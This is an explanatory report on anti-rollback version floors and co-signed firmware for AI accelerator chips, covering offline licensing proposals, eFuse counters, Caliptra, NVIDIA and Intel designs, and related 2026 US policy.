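# Anti-Rollback and Minimum Firmware Versions on AI Chips Whose Code Two Parties Sign

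## Why a valid signature does not stop a downgrade

Anti-rollback protection is a security feature that stops a chip from running out-of-date versions of its firmware, the low-level code that starts the hardware and controls how it operates. Phones and servers commonly have it, as do some of the processors used to train and run AI models. Manufacturers adopted it to deal with ordinary bugs, so that once a company has fixed a security flaw, an attacker cannot bring it back by reinstalling the version that had it.

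Anti-rollback gains a second use if governments want AI chips to enforce rules about who may use them. Several researchers have proposed enforcing such rules through policy firmware, which could, for example, refuse to compute without a valid licence. The owner's easiest way around the rule would be to load an older release that the manufacturer signed before the rule existed, which is called a rollback or downgrade. A chip can block this by storing a version floor, the lowest version it will accept, and never letting that value fall.

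Anti-rollback is harder to manage when two parties must sign the code. One is the vendor, which designs the chip and writes its firmware. The other is an oversight body, a public or multilateral organisation whose signature the chip also requires. Someone then has to decide when to raise the minimum firmware version, and a bad decision is hard to undo. No publicly documented AI chip appears to work this way, so most of the evidence comes from chips that have two signers for commercial reasons, from published firmware specifications, and from proposals for governing AI hardware.

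### How a chip checks its firmware

When an AI chip powers on, it first runs the boot ROM, a small program built into the silicon at the factory that nobody can change afterwards. The boot ROM reads the rest of the firmware, usually from flash memory on the same board, and determines whether to run it. Anyone with access to the board may be able to rewrite that memory, so the firmware's presence there doesn't show where it came from.

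A digital signature lets a chip check that its firmware came from the vendor and has not been altered. The vendor runs the finished firmware image through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint called a hash, and combines the hash with a secret private key to produce the signature. The chip holds the matching public key, or a hash of it. At each start, the boot ROM hashes the firmware image and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. If someone has altered even a single bit of the image, the hash is different, the test fails and the chip does not start. If the test succeeds, the boot ROM passes control to the firmware, which often checks the next piece of code in the same way. Engineers call this sequence secure boot.

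A successful signature check shows that the vendor once signed these exact bytes, but not that the vendor still wants anyone to run them. The check depends only on the image, its signature and the vendor's key, so publishing a newer release does not make the old image fail. The vendor cannot recall the old image because customers keep copies. A chip that is starting up generally has no network connection or trusted clock, so it cannot determine which release is current or enforce an expiry date.

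The vendor could block old releases by revoking the signing key, so that the chip stops trusting anything signed with it, but the chip would then also reject every good release signed with that key. A more selective method uses a security version number inside the signed image. The vendor raises this number only when older releases should no longer be accepted, whereas the ordinary release number changes with every update. The boot code compares the security version number with the floor, a stored value that can only increase, and refuses any image whose number is below it. Because the signature also covers the number, the chip's owner cannot relabel an old image as a new one.

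### Offline licensing

Offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it holds an unused licence from a regulator, is the most useful example of policy firmware for what follows. The idea comes from two January 2024 reports, one by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers and the other from the RAND Corporation. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) turned it into a minimal design that a vendor could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips already sold.

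A licence in this design is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it permits, the identity of the chip it is for, and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under seven days.

After secure boot, the firmware looks in the chip's memory for a licence and runs four tests on it. The chip identity must match. The licence number must exceed the largest one the chip has already used. The allowance must be a sensible quantity (not negative, for instance). The signature must match the regulator's public key. If a licence passes, the firmware records its number, adds the permitted cycles to a meter and lets the chip run while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.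 If it finds none, it reports an error and blocks all computation until the owner supplies one. The scheme is called "offline" because the owner needs no permanent connection to the regulator. The owner could even request licences by email.

Petrie marks two hardware features as highly important: firmware verification with rollback protection, and non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its contents without power) that an attacker cannot easily modify. The memory matters because an owner who could erase the record of used licences could reuse the same licence forever. Petrie suggests that a chip without such memory could instead generate a fresh request at every start and wait for the regulator to sign it, but he offers no substitute for rollback protection.

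In a firmware-only design, only the firmware checks the licence. An owner who has kept a release from before licensing can write it to the flash memory and restart the chip. The owner doesn't need to forge a signature or break any cryptography, because the boot ROM finds the vendor's genuine signature on the old release and runs it. The old code has no meter and no licence check, so the chip computes without limit. Validly signed firmware that lacks the licensing rule is called permissive firmware.

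The downgrade is also easy to repeat. Petrie argues that a licensing scheme most needs protection against attacks that work at low cost on thousands of chips, and a file that unlocks one chip would unlock every chip of the same model with an equally low floor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a physical attack that disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that a bad signature passes. This can defeat secure boot on devices without protection against it, but it takes precise timing and physical access to each device. Without a floor, an attacker could downgrade the firmware instead.

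Petrie proposes that the factory raise the floor on new chips before sale, and that owners of chips already in use raise it when they first install the licensing firmware. The regulator should then confirm the change, ideally through attestation, a signed report from the chip about its own state. The plan is weakest where it relies on existing owners, because those with the most reason to avoid licensing also have the most reason not to raise the floor. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where possible. Otherwise, regulators could make it a condition of favourable treatment for future chip purchases, and vendors a condition of warranty.

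Outsiders cannot easily judge how close real chips come to these requirements. Petrie relies on NVIDIA's product brief for its H100 processor, which lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation, and infers from the rollback protection that the chip has secure memory for a minimum version. That inference is sound, but a regulator would still not know how much of the memory remains free or who can write to it. Based on this evidence, Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months to build and a more robust version six, but warns that the chip architecture details needed to settle the matter are not public.

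### Why a second signer

In Petrie's design the regulator signs licences, but the vendor alone signs firmware. The regulator's public key sits inside the firmware image, where the vendor's signature protects it from tampering by the owner but not by the vendor. The vendor could sign a new release with a different key, or with no licence check at all, and give it a security version that meets the floor. Petrie proposes that several regulators might sign each licence, perhaps two out of three, which would make false licences harder to produce but would have no effect on firmware that does not check for them.

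Petrie sees other weaknesses in the vendor's role. Someone might steal its signing key or persuade an employee to insert a back door. He would also keep vendors out of licensing decisions, because refusing their own customers could hurt their reputations. He wants outside auditors to review the design because manufacturers may care more about low cost and few disruptions than about security.

Co-signing addresses this by having the chip run firmware only if both the vendor and the oversight body have signed it. The oversight body wants assurance that the policy will stay in place even if the vendor changes its mind, comes under pressure or loses control of its key. For this, it needs to be able to refuse to sign firmware, but it does not need to write any itself.

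The vendor's interests are more mixed. It wants to ship repairs quickly and avoid disabling machines its customers have paid for, and a second signature delays every urgent fix. But Petrie points out that licensing might let vendors sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise block. Co-signing also gives the vendor some protection, since the oversight body cannot install code on the chips by itself.

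NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, has rejected built-in controls. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a mechanism for remotely disabling processors would create a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The objection is strong against licensing, because every chip that depended on licences would eventually halt if the regulator stopped issuing them or lost the ability to. It is weaker against the second signature, which takes away one party's power to change the firmware alone. A chip could require two signatures on firmware that enforces no usage rules.

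Petrie and Aarne take shared authority further in a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. They propose placing a dedicated "guarantee processor", which monitors how an AI chip is used, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. One design requirement is that the rules can change if, and only if, enough stakeholders named in advance authorise the change. Different kinds of update could need approval from different stakeholders, and an update could alter the rules for accepting later ones. The aim is a device that rival governments could rely on without having to trust one company or one another.

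This is much closer to co-signing than anything in the 2024 design, but a rule for approving updates does not cover raising a floor. Dedicated hardware would also be slow to arrive. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to build it into the leading chip designs, and then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Any scheme needed sooner must use the boot ROMs, keys and floors that vendors have already designed, or components added to finished chips.

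### Law and vendor programmes in late 2026

The Chip Security Act is the US bill closest to a mandate, but it does not require policy firmware. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and in June a House member offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism" able to show whether someone has diverted them illegally. The mechanism could be firmware, but it could also be on-site audits or periodic declarations by a reliable company. The amendment explicitly does not direct the department to require a kill switch or anything else that may hinder a chip's functions, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States.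 It has no rule on who signs firmware, so it names no second signer. It does require the department to study ways of preventing unauthorised use, which leaves some room for stronger measures later. On 3 December 2026, the last of the congressional leaders whose consent the bill needed agreed to include it in the final defence package with minimal changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

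Vendor programmes have also moved towards locating chips and away from controlling them. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programmes, which now require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI processors to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software reports where processors are for US government audits and, by NVIDIA's count, already covers more than 100,000 of them, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers and only reads data. It cannot disable a processor or change its behaviour. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* attributes this limit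 to NVIDIA's wish to avoid suspicions of a kill switch. As these outlets describe it, the programme gives no outside body a say over which firmware the chips accept.

### Six releases of one firmware

To see what the floor does, suppose a vendor publishes six releases, R1 to R6, for one model of AI chip. R1 and R2 predate the oversight body's involvement, so they carry only the vendor's signature and enforce no policy. They differ in small ways that don't affect security, and both have security version 1. R3 and R4, at version 2, are the first co-signed releases and the first to require a licence. Their policy code turns out to have a flaw that lets an owner run the chip without a licence. R5, at version 3, fixes the flaw. R6, at version 4, also enforces the policy but has a bug that halts long jobs.

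| Release | Security version | Signed by | Behaviour | Floor at 1 | Floor at 2 | Floor at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | Vendor | No policy | Boots | Refused | Refused |
| R2 | 1 | Vendor | No policy | Boots | Refused | Refused |
| R3 | 2 | Both | Policy, with a hole | Boots | Boots | Refused |
| R4 | 2 | Both | Policy, with a hole | Boots | Boots | Refused |
| R5 | 3 | Both | Policy, hole closed | Boots | Boots | Boots |
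| R6 | 4 | Both | Policy, but halts long jobs | Boots | Boots | Boots |

The table isolates the floor by supposing that every release passes whatever signature check the chip makes. A release boots if its security version equals or exceeds the floor. (Some descriptions, including Petrie and Aarne's, have the chip demand a number greater than the stored value, which shifts the count by one and changes nothing else.)

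With the floor at 1, the policy is in practice voluntary. Even if the vendor and the oversight body have released R5 and urged everyone to install it, an owner who prefers R1 can go back to it at any time. Raising the floor to 2 shuts out the permissive releases but leaves R3 and R4 available, so an owner who has read about the hole can install R3 on purpose. Petrie warns of this case, in which one flawed release remains exploitable indefinitely on chips whose floor still admits it. An unwilling owner can avoid the repair in R5 until the floor is raised to 3.

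A chip built from the start to require both signatures would reject R1 and R2 at any floor, but it still needs the floor to block R3. Both parties signed R3 in good faith before anyone knew of the hole, and their signatures remain as valid as the vendor's single signature on R1.

R6, however, is a reason to keep the floor at 3. At that floor, an owner whose long jobs keep halting under R6 can return to R5 and keep working with the policy intact. If the floor were 4, the chip would reject every release older than R6, and the owner would have to wait for a new release that both parties had signed.

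## How a chip stores and checks a version floor

The version floor is the lowest security version a chip will accept. It is separate from the release number and from the running version, which is the security version of the firmware now on the chip. For example, a chip running R6 with a floor of 3 has release number 6 and running version 4.

In CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, the running image's security version is `current_svn` and the floor is `min_svn`. CHIPS Alliance is an industry group that publishes open hardware designs, and the specification belongs to Caliptra, its design for the security block inside data-centre chips. In the specification's example, a release has a `current_svn` of 10 and a `min_svn` of 7, so a device running it still accepts versions 7, 8 and 9, but not 6. Whoever deploys the firmware can raise the minimum later,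 once the new release has proved reliable. Because the chip stores only the minimum, someone who reads its permanent memory does not learn which version it is running.

### From power-on to the comparison

Most chips store the version floor in eFuses, one-time programmable bits that software can burn from 0 to 1 but nothing can reset to 0. Caliptra uses two small processors, each of which starts from its own boot ROM. Caliptra Core makes the security decisions, and a separate microcontroller, the MCU, reads and burns the fuses.

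When the chip powers on, the MCU's ROM reads the floor from the fuses and copies it into registers that Caliptra Core can read. Core's ROM then checks the signature on the firmware image. It must do this before checking the security version inside the image, because only the signature protects that version from tampering. If the version is lower than the floor, Core's ROM rejects the image, unless someone has burned a separate fuse that turns the version check off. If the version is equal to or higher than the floor, the firmware runs.

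An image with a higher version can also cause the MCU's ROM to burn more fuses, which raises the floor. Only ROM code can do this, and it finishes before any updatable firmware takes control. An attacker who takes over the running firmware therefore cannot raise the floor so high that the chip rejects every existing release.

Caliptra also checks the version when an update arrives, so the running firmware can reject an old release before installing it and avoid a failed restart. The security still comes from the later check in ROM, because an owner with access to the board can bypass the update process and write an old image straight to flash memory.

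NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes much the same comparison on Jetson Orin, a family of small embedded computers. A component loads if its software version is equal to or higher than the hardware's version. If it is higher, the boot software may also burn fuses to match. If it is lower, the boot stops. NVIDIA demonstrates this by installing version 3 of UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system, and then writing version 1 over it. At the next start, the log shows a version mismatch, with 3 expected and 1 found, and the boot stops.

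In this example, NVIDIA puts the floors for UEFI and other later components in a configuration file called MB1-BCT and uses fuses only for the version of that file. Jetson processors do not have enough fuses for every component, and customers can change which components they use. At each start, the device checks the file against the fuses and then checks the later components against the file. To raise the UEFI floor, a customer edits the file, increases the file's own version and installs it with the new UEFI. If the file's version stayed the same, the device would still accept the old file and the old UEFI floor in it.

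Caliptra can also keep separate floors for other components, using a manifest that lists up to 127 of them. Each component can have its own group of fuses, or components that always update together can share one. This protection is optional, so if the firmware has no manifest, or a component has no fuses assigned, the chip skips the individual check and relies on the floor for the whole firmware bundle. An oversight body would therefore need to know which component contains the policy code and which floor covers it.

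### Counting with bits that cannot be cleared

A counter stored in fuses can use a thermometer code, which gives each step its own fuse. Burned fuses fill up from one end, like the liquid in a thermometer, and the value is the number of burned fuses. Ordinary binary does not work because counting up sometimes means clearing a bit, and a burned fuse cannot be cleared. Going from 1 (01) to 2 (10), for example, means setting the left bit and clearing the right one. Burning the left bit alone gives 11, which is 3, so the counter skips 2.

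| Floor | Ordinary binary | Does the step from the previous value clear a bit? | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | – | 0000 |
| 1 | 001 | No | 0001 |
| 2 | 010 | Yes | 0011 |
| 3 | 011 | No | 0111 |
| 4 | 100 | Yes | 1111 |

CHIPS Alliance calls this a one-hot code, although engineers often reserve that name for codes with exactly one bit set. The chipmaker Microchip documents a design with 255 fuses, which the hardware converts into an 8-bit number that firmware can read but not write. Microchip warns that burning the fuses in the wrong pattern makes the hardware decode the wrong value.

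Thermometer coding takes a lot of space. Thirty-two ordinary bits can represent more than four billion values, but with 32 fuses the floor can rise only 32 times. No other code could allow more, because every raise must burn at least one new fuse. NVIDIA gives the Jetson configuration file four groups of 32 fuses, so its version can rise 128 times. Caliptra allots 128 bits to the floor for its core firmware and another 128 to the floor for the SoC manifest, a signed list of the other firmware the chip loads. Each individual component gets 32 bits.

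Designers also have to allow for faulty fuses. Error-correcting codes, the usual remedy in computer memory, do not suit a counter in fuses. They store extra check bits calculated from the data, and each time the counter is raised, some of those bits would have to go from 1 back to 0, which a burned fuse cannot do. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* warns that the integrity check will most likely fail once two bits have been burned.

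The recommended alternative uses three fuses for each bit and reads the bit as 1 if any of the three is 1. A floor of 1 then appears as 000111, and a floor of 2 as 111111. A majority vote among the three would still give the correct bit if one fuse were stuck at 0 or had falsely turned into a 1. CHIPS Alliance prefers the "any of three" rule because a fuse is far more likely to stick at 0 than to turn into a 1 by itself, and this rule reads the bit correctly even with two stuck fuses. However, one false 1 can raise the floor by a step.

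Storing three copies of each bit reduces the number of times the version floor can be raised, unless the hardware has extra fuses for the copies. A component's 32 fuses can hold ten tripled bits, and the specification's sample configuration uses eight. If the 128 fuses for the core firmware also had to hold three copies of each bit, that floor could be raised only 42 times.

A power failure while the ROM is raising the floor does little harm. Suppose the ROM is raising the floor from 2 to 4 and the power fails when it has reached 3. The floor has not fallen, and at the next start the ROM reads that the floor requested in the signed image is still 4 and burns the remaining fuses. However, a failure after the ROM has burned only one copy of the last bit could leave that bit without its spare copies. One burned copy is enough to make the bit read as 1, and the ROM burns fuses only when the requested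 floor exceeds the value it reads, so it would not burn the spare copies at the next start.

Once every fuse has burned, the chip keeps enforcing the highest floor, but nobody can raise it again. CHIPS Alliance expects this to be rare, because `current_svn` can advance while `min_svn` stays the same. However, the specification also rejects any individual component whose `current_svn` is too large for its fuses to represent. With eight bits, the highest possible security version is 8. Every later release would also have to be numbered 8, so the floor could not separate a repaired release from a flawed one.

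Whether the fuses last depends on how long the chip stays in use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, assume that AI chips last around three years. Raising the floor monthly over that period would take 36 steps, which is more than 32 bits allow but well within 128. With only eight bits, the vendor could raise the floor about once every four and a half months. A vendor and an oversight body sharing a small counter would have to raise the floor only to block releases that are dangerous to leave in circulation.

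### Raising the floor automatically or on command

MITRE's *MID-030*, part of a security guide for makers of embedded devices, compares two ways of deciding when to raise the floor. In the automatic method, the boot ROM raises the floor as soon as a newer image has passed its checks and loaded. This gives an attacker no time to roll back to the old release, but it also prevents the owner from rolling back if the new one is faulty. The vendor can still repackage the old code under a new version number.

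If the floor is raised on command, it stays where it is until an authorised management service sends a secure message confirming that the new release works. Until then, the owner or an attacker can return the device to the old release. Someone could also block the message, which MITRE treats as a way to disable the device, since it might never accept the new firmware or start operating.

Under a usage policy, the owner of an AI chip may want to block the message that raises the version floor, to keep the option of loading permissive firmware. The owner usually controls the network that carries the message, and could block it indefinitely if the chip keeps working while it waits. Raising the floor on command would therefore need some penalty for never completing the update, such as refusing to issue further licences. Even this would not affect an owner who had already gone back to firmware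 that needs no licence.

Caliptra always raises its floors during boot, but it uses two rules to decide how far. The floors for the core firmware and the SoC manifest follow the image's own security version. The floors for individual components, and for the manifest that lists them, follow a separate `min_svn` field in the signed data.

| What the floor protects | What sets the new floor | Floor after a release at version 10 starts |
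|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's core firmware | The image's own version | 10 |
| SoC manifest, including the MCU's main firmware | The manifest's own version | 10 |
| Manifest of component versions | `min_svn` in its header | 7, if that is the value requested |
| Individual component | `min_svn` in its entry | 7, if that is the value requested |

The arrangement with a version of 10 and a minimum of 7 is therefore possible only for the last two rows. If R6 were core firmware, starting it once would raise the floor to 4, and an owner affected by its halting bug could not return to R5. If R6 were a component with a `current_svn` of 4 and a `min_svn` of 3, the owner could still return to R5. Its signers could raise the minimum to 4 in a later release without sending a separate command to each chip, but the floor would rise only on chips whose owners installed that release.

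By default, Jetson's boot software does not raise the minimum configuration-file version stored in fuses unless the customer has burned an opt-in fuse. If the device keeps a backup copy of the file, NVIDIA uses the lower of the two copies' versions to decide whether to raise the floor, so a successful start from the new copy does not immediately make the backup unusable.

### Keeping the number somewhere else

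A designer short of fuses might store the floor in ordinary flash memory, but an owner can defeat that with a replay attack. The owner copies the entire flash before an update and writes the copy back afterwards, restoring the old firmware and the old floor together. Encrypting or signing the stored number does not prevent this, because the old copy still passes the chip's checks.

*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) addresses the same attack on the saved data of cloud applications. The system increases a hardware counter each time an application saves its state and records the counter's value with the saved data. If the counter is higher than the recorded value when the application starts, someone has probably restored an old copy, and the application halts.

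Several kinds of counter could store a version floor. A trusted platform module (TPM), a security component found in many computers, has a counter that can be increased between 300,000 and 1.4 million times, at about 25 milliseconds per increase. Some flash chips have a replay-protected memory block, which accepts only authenticated writes and keeps its own counter. That counter can be increased 2<sup>32</sup> − 1 times, or about 4.3 billion, at about 20 milliseconds per increase. Either limit is higher than any realistic number of firmware releases.

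These counters may sit outside the AI chip, which is a drawback for a version floor. If the chip cannot recognise its own counter, the owner could replace it with a new one that starts from zero. Hartono and colleagues detect replacement by tying the counter to a secret key when the system is first set up, and they assume that an attacker cannot reset or tamper with the counter. That assumption is harder to defend when the attacker owns the hardware and has it for years. With fuses inside the AI chip, the chip does not need to recognise a separate part, but it still has to resist physical tampering.

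External counters also recover less well from interruptions than fuses do. In CRISP, if a crash occurs after the application has saved its new state but before the counter has increased, the two no longer match and the application will not start again. If an interruption occurs while Caliptra's fuses are being updated to raise the floor, they still hold a valid floor, and the ROM can finish raising it at the next boot.

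Licensing also needs a counter, but one that changes much more often than a version floor. O'Gara and colleagues suggest flash memory for quantities that increase frequently, perhaps with a capacitor that supplies enough power to save the latest value if someone cuts the electricity. They consider fuses practical only for rare events whose total stays low, such as licence activations. But the roughly weekly licences in Petrie's illustration would use about 156 steps in three years, more than Jetson's 128 fuses could record. A chip with such short licences would probably need rewritable secure memory for the licence count, even if it kept the version floor in fuses.

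### Cancelling keys and matching signatures

A chip can also block old firmware without comparing version numbers, for example by canceling the key that signed it. Intel's *AN 933* (2020) describes this method for Stratix 10, a chip whose circuits customers can reconfigure. Signing keys carry cancellation numbers, each with a corresponding eFuse. Once someone burns that fuse, the chip rejects any firmware whose signature chain includes a key with that number.

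A vendor could get the effect of a floor by signing R1 and R2 with one key, R3 and R4 with another, and so on, then cancelling the oldest key to withdraw the releases it signed. The vendor could also cancel keys out of order. If R6 had its own key, the vendor could block R6 and leave R5 available, which a version floor cannot do because it removes releases only from the oldest upwards.

The vendor has to plan ahead and use a new key for each group of releases it might want to withdraw separately. Chips often have little room for recording cancelled keys. Caliptra's recommended layout provides four bits for cancelling elliptic-curve keys in each set, compared with 128 for the core firmware's version floor. This limit makes cancellation better suited to dealing with a stolen key than to routine updates.

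NVIDIA has used another method, in which one firmware image carries several signatures for different fuse values. The Linux kernel's *fwsec.rs* shows this method. The file is part of nova-core, an open-source driver for NVIDIA processors that prepares FWSEC, security firmware that helps start the processor. According to the Linux kernel's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, the image has room for several 384-byte signatures, and a field called `signature_versions` identifies them.

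The driver reads a version number from the chip's fuses and checks whether the bit for that number is set in `signature_versions`. If so, it copies the matching signature into the image. If not, it stops with the error "no matching signature". Suppose an image carries signatures for fuse versions 1, 2 and 3, so that `signature_versions` is 1110 in binary, with bit 0 on the right. On a chip at fuse version 2, the driver finds bit 2 set. One set bit lies to its right, so the driver skips one signature and uses the second. On a chip at fuse version 4, the driver finds no match because bit 4 isn't set.

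An old image stops working after the fuse value is raised because nobody signed it for the new value. If the vendor decided that an old image was still safe, it could add a signature for the new value without changing the code. With an ordinary floor, it would have to reissue the old code under a higher security version.

The protection works only if the processor itself rejects signatures made for a different fuse value, because the driver is open source and an owner could rewrite it to insert any of the signatures in the image. The processor very likely does reject them, since otherwise there would be little reason for the driver to choose a signature by fuse value, but the driver code does not show the hardware's check. The documentation is also current only up to Ampere, the generation before the H100's.

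### Public evidence on the H100 and its successors

NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its successor, Blackwell, start differently from Ampere. The Linux kernel's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a dedicated security processor, the FSP, that starts from ROM inside the chip. The driver sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP verifies and starts that firmware, which then verifies and loads the main management software. The driver no longer runs the FWSEC step in which nova-core selects a signature, and the description includes no fuse version or floor. Hopper may still have one, because the FSP finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads and could make the check without involving the driver.

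In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues used experiments, patents, forum posts and the open parts of NVIDIA's software to work out how the H100 protects customers' data from the operator of the machine. They report that on boards with an external security chip, both that chip and the FSP's ROM authenticate the FSP's firmware. However, they found little public information about the FSP and could not establish how another security processor, SEC2, receives its updates.

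They also note that secure boot cannot guarantee that signed firmware has not been revoked, and describe attestation as the remedy. If NVIDIA raised the version floor every time it revoked a release, the chip would reject revoked firmware on its own. Their account therefore suggests that some revoked releases can still start on an H100, though they did not report testing this.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software rollback among the attacks that the chips' confidential-computing mode is meant to address. It explains that secure boot admits only firmware NVIDIA has signed, but it does not describe a counter or a set of fuses to stop rollback. NVIDIA clearly knows that a signature check is not enough to stop it, since its *Bootloader Ratcheting* describes a check at boot that compares the software's version with one stored in a fuse.

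Some of NVIDIA's support documents suggest a version floor but are ambiguous. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers using NVIDIA's secure mode with Hopper system firmware 1.8.0 or later that rollback to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA will not help customers who install it. The *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* give 1.8.0 as the minimum for one confidential-computing mode on the H100 and H200, but that minimum applies to using the mode, not to starting the chip. The *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a section on forcing a firmware downgrade, which is compatible with a floor because a floor still permits downgrades to any version at or above it.

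These documents, together with the H100 product brief that Petrie relied on, make it likely that the H100 has some form of hardware rollback protection. They do not specify how many times the floor can be raised, how many of those raises NVIDIA has used, which components the protection covers, or whether the floor rises automatically. Someone with an H100 could estimate its current floor by installing successively older releases until the chip no longer started, but this would not show how many raises remain.

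## How existing chips divide the floor between two signers

Several chips already let two parties sign their firmware. The second party is normally a customer, such as a carmaker or cloud company, that wants its own control over the code in its products. In some designs both parties sign the same code, and in others each signs its own part. The two parties may share one version floor or have one each.

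Of the designs below, Caliptra comes closest to AI hardware, because its main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, covers graphics processors and other accelerators.

### Intel Stratix 10: two signatures, two sets of fuses

Intel always signs the firmware for Stratix 10, its reconfigurable chip. If the device's owner turns on co-signing, the chip checks both Intel's signature and the owner's before loading the firmware, according to Intel.

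An owner who wants to co-sign Intel's firmware must first program its own root key into the chip. It then builds what Intel (2023) calls a signature chain, in which the root key authenticates one or more signing keys. The owner co-signs a release by signing Intel's firmware file with the last key in the chain. That key needs permission to sign code, and it has a cancellation number.

Stratix 10 blocks old firmware by cancelling signing keys, and it has one set of eFuses for cancelling Intel's keys and another for the owner's. Because the chip needs two valid signatures, cancelling either of the keys that signed a release blocks it. Suppose Intel signed R3 with its key 6 and R5 with its key 7, while the owner signed R3 with its key 0 and R5 with its key 1. The owner could block R3 by cancelling Intel's key 6 or its own key 0, and R5 would still run.

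The choice of which key to cancel matters if the owner later wants R3 back. If the owner cancelled only its own key 0, it could sign R3 again with key 1, and the chip should accept it because Intel's signature is still valid. If the owner cancelled Intel's key 6, it could not bring R3 back unless Intel signed it with a newer key. Cancelling an owner key also makes the chip reject everything else that depends on that key, which may include the circuit designs the customer has loaded onto it.

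Intel decides which cancellation number each firmware release carries, but the device's user sends the command that burns the fuses, even Intel's own. Intel's *Updating Firmware Cancellation ID Fuses* gives the example of blocking all firmware from before version 20.2 of Quartus Prime, Intel's design software. The user lists Intel's numbers 0 to 6 in a fuse file, sends the command and restarts the chip. The user can cancel old owner keys in the same step. Intel tells owners to do this only after updating the firmware, presumably so the chip always has a release it can start.

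If Intel finds a serious flaw, it can publish a fixed release under a new number, but each chip will still accept the flawed release until its user burns the fuse. Users can burn it without turning on co-signing or any other security feature.

### NVIDIA DRIVE: one floor from two fuse values

NVIDIA's DRIVE computers, which carmakers build into vehicles, have two groups of fuses for the version of NVIDIA's own firmware. NVIDIA burns one group on its production line, and software cannot change it afterwards. The other group belongs to the equipment maker (the company that builds the chip into a product), and boot software can burn it after the device has been sold.

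The chip adds the two values to get the floor. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, part of the DRIVE OS 5.1 guide, explains the arrangement in detail. In DriveOS 7, NVIDIA uses the same sum and still burns its own fuses only on the production line.

Suppose NVIDIA sets the factory value to 2, and the boot software later burns three of the equipment maker's fuses. The floor is then 2 + 3 = 5, so the chip refuses version 4 of the firmware and accepts version 5 or later. If NVIDIA finds a serious flaw in the older versions, it can give new chips a factory value of 5, so that they have the higher floor before any customer does anything.

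| Chip | NVIDIA's factory value | Equipment maker's fuses burned | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early batch, when sold | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Early batch, after updates | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Later batch, when sold | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Later batch, if someone burns three fuses anyway | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The last row shows why nobody should burn a fixed number of fuses on every chip. If the newest release were version 6, a chip with a floor of 8 could not run any release. NVIDIA's boot software probably avoids this, because it compares the installed firmware's version with the fuses before burning any.

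The two groups also differ in size. For MB1, the first firmware that the boot ROM loads, the factory value has seven bits (0 to 127) and the equipment maker has 32 fuses, so the floor can reach 127 + 32 = 159. For the video decoder's firmware, the factory value has only two bits and the equipment maker has 16 fuses, so the floor can reach 3 + 16 = 19.

Once NVIDIA has sold a chip, it cannot raise the floor by itself. It can publish a release with a higher version number, which sits in the signed part of the file's header. When the customer installs that release, a bootloader called quickboot compares the release's version with the fuses and may burn more fuses in the equipment maker's group. Quickboot burns them only if the equipment maker has burned a one-bit opt-in fuse. It also checks two supply voltages and the chip's temperature. If these are unsuitable for burning fuses, quickboot starts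 the device anyway and tries again the next time the device starts.

A customer could therefore keep the floor from rising by leaving the opt-in fuse unprogrammed or never installing the newer release. Someone with physical control of the device might also be able to do this by holding the voltage or temperature outside the range that quickboot accepts.

The opt-in fuse is also weak protection for the customer. NVIDIA notes in the 5.1 guide that the check is "software enforced only", so nothing in the hardware stops boot software from burning the fuses without the customer's consent. On devices with a particular security fuse burned, quickboot locks fuse programming before it starts the operating system, so malicious software cannot raise the floor later. The risk on those devices comes mainly from someone who can alter or take control of quickboot. The opt-in fuse is still in use and has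 its own section in *Version Control and Anti-Rollback*, a chapter of NVIDIA's DriveOS 7.2.5 guide that NVIDIA last updated in August 2026.

The protection also depends on which code compares the firmware's version with the floor. The boot ROM checks MB1's version before running it, and MB1 checks its own version when it starts. In DRIVE OS 5.1, however, the firmware for Falcon, a family of small processors inside NVIDIA's chips, only checks its own version. NVIDIA listed an earlier check by the loader as still to be determined. A self-check cannot stop a release that NVIDIA signed before adding the check, so a floor meant to block permissive firmware must be enforced by code that runs earlier.

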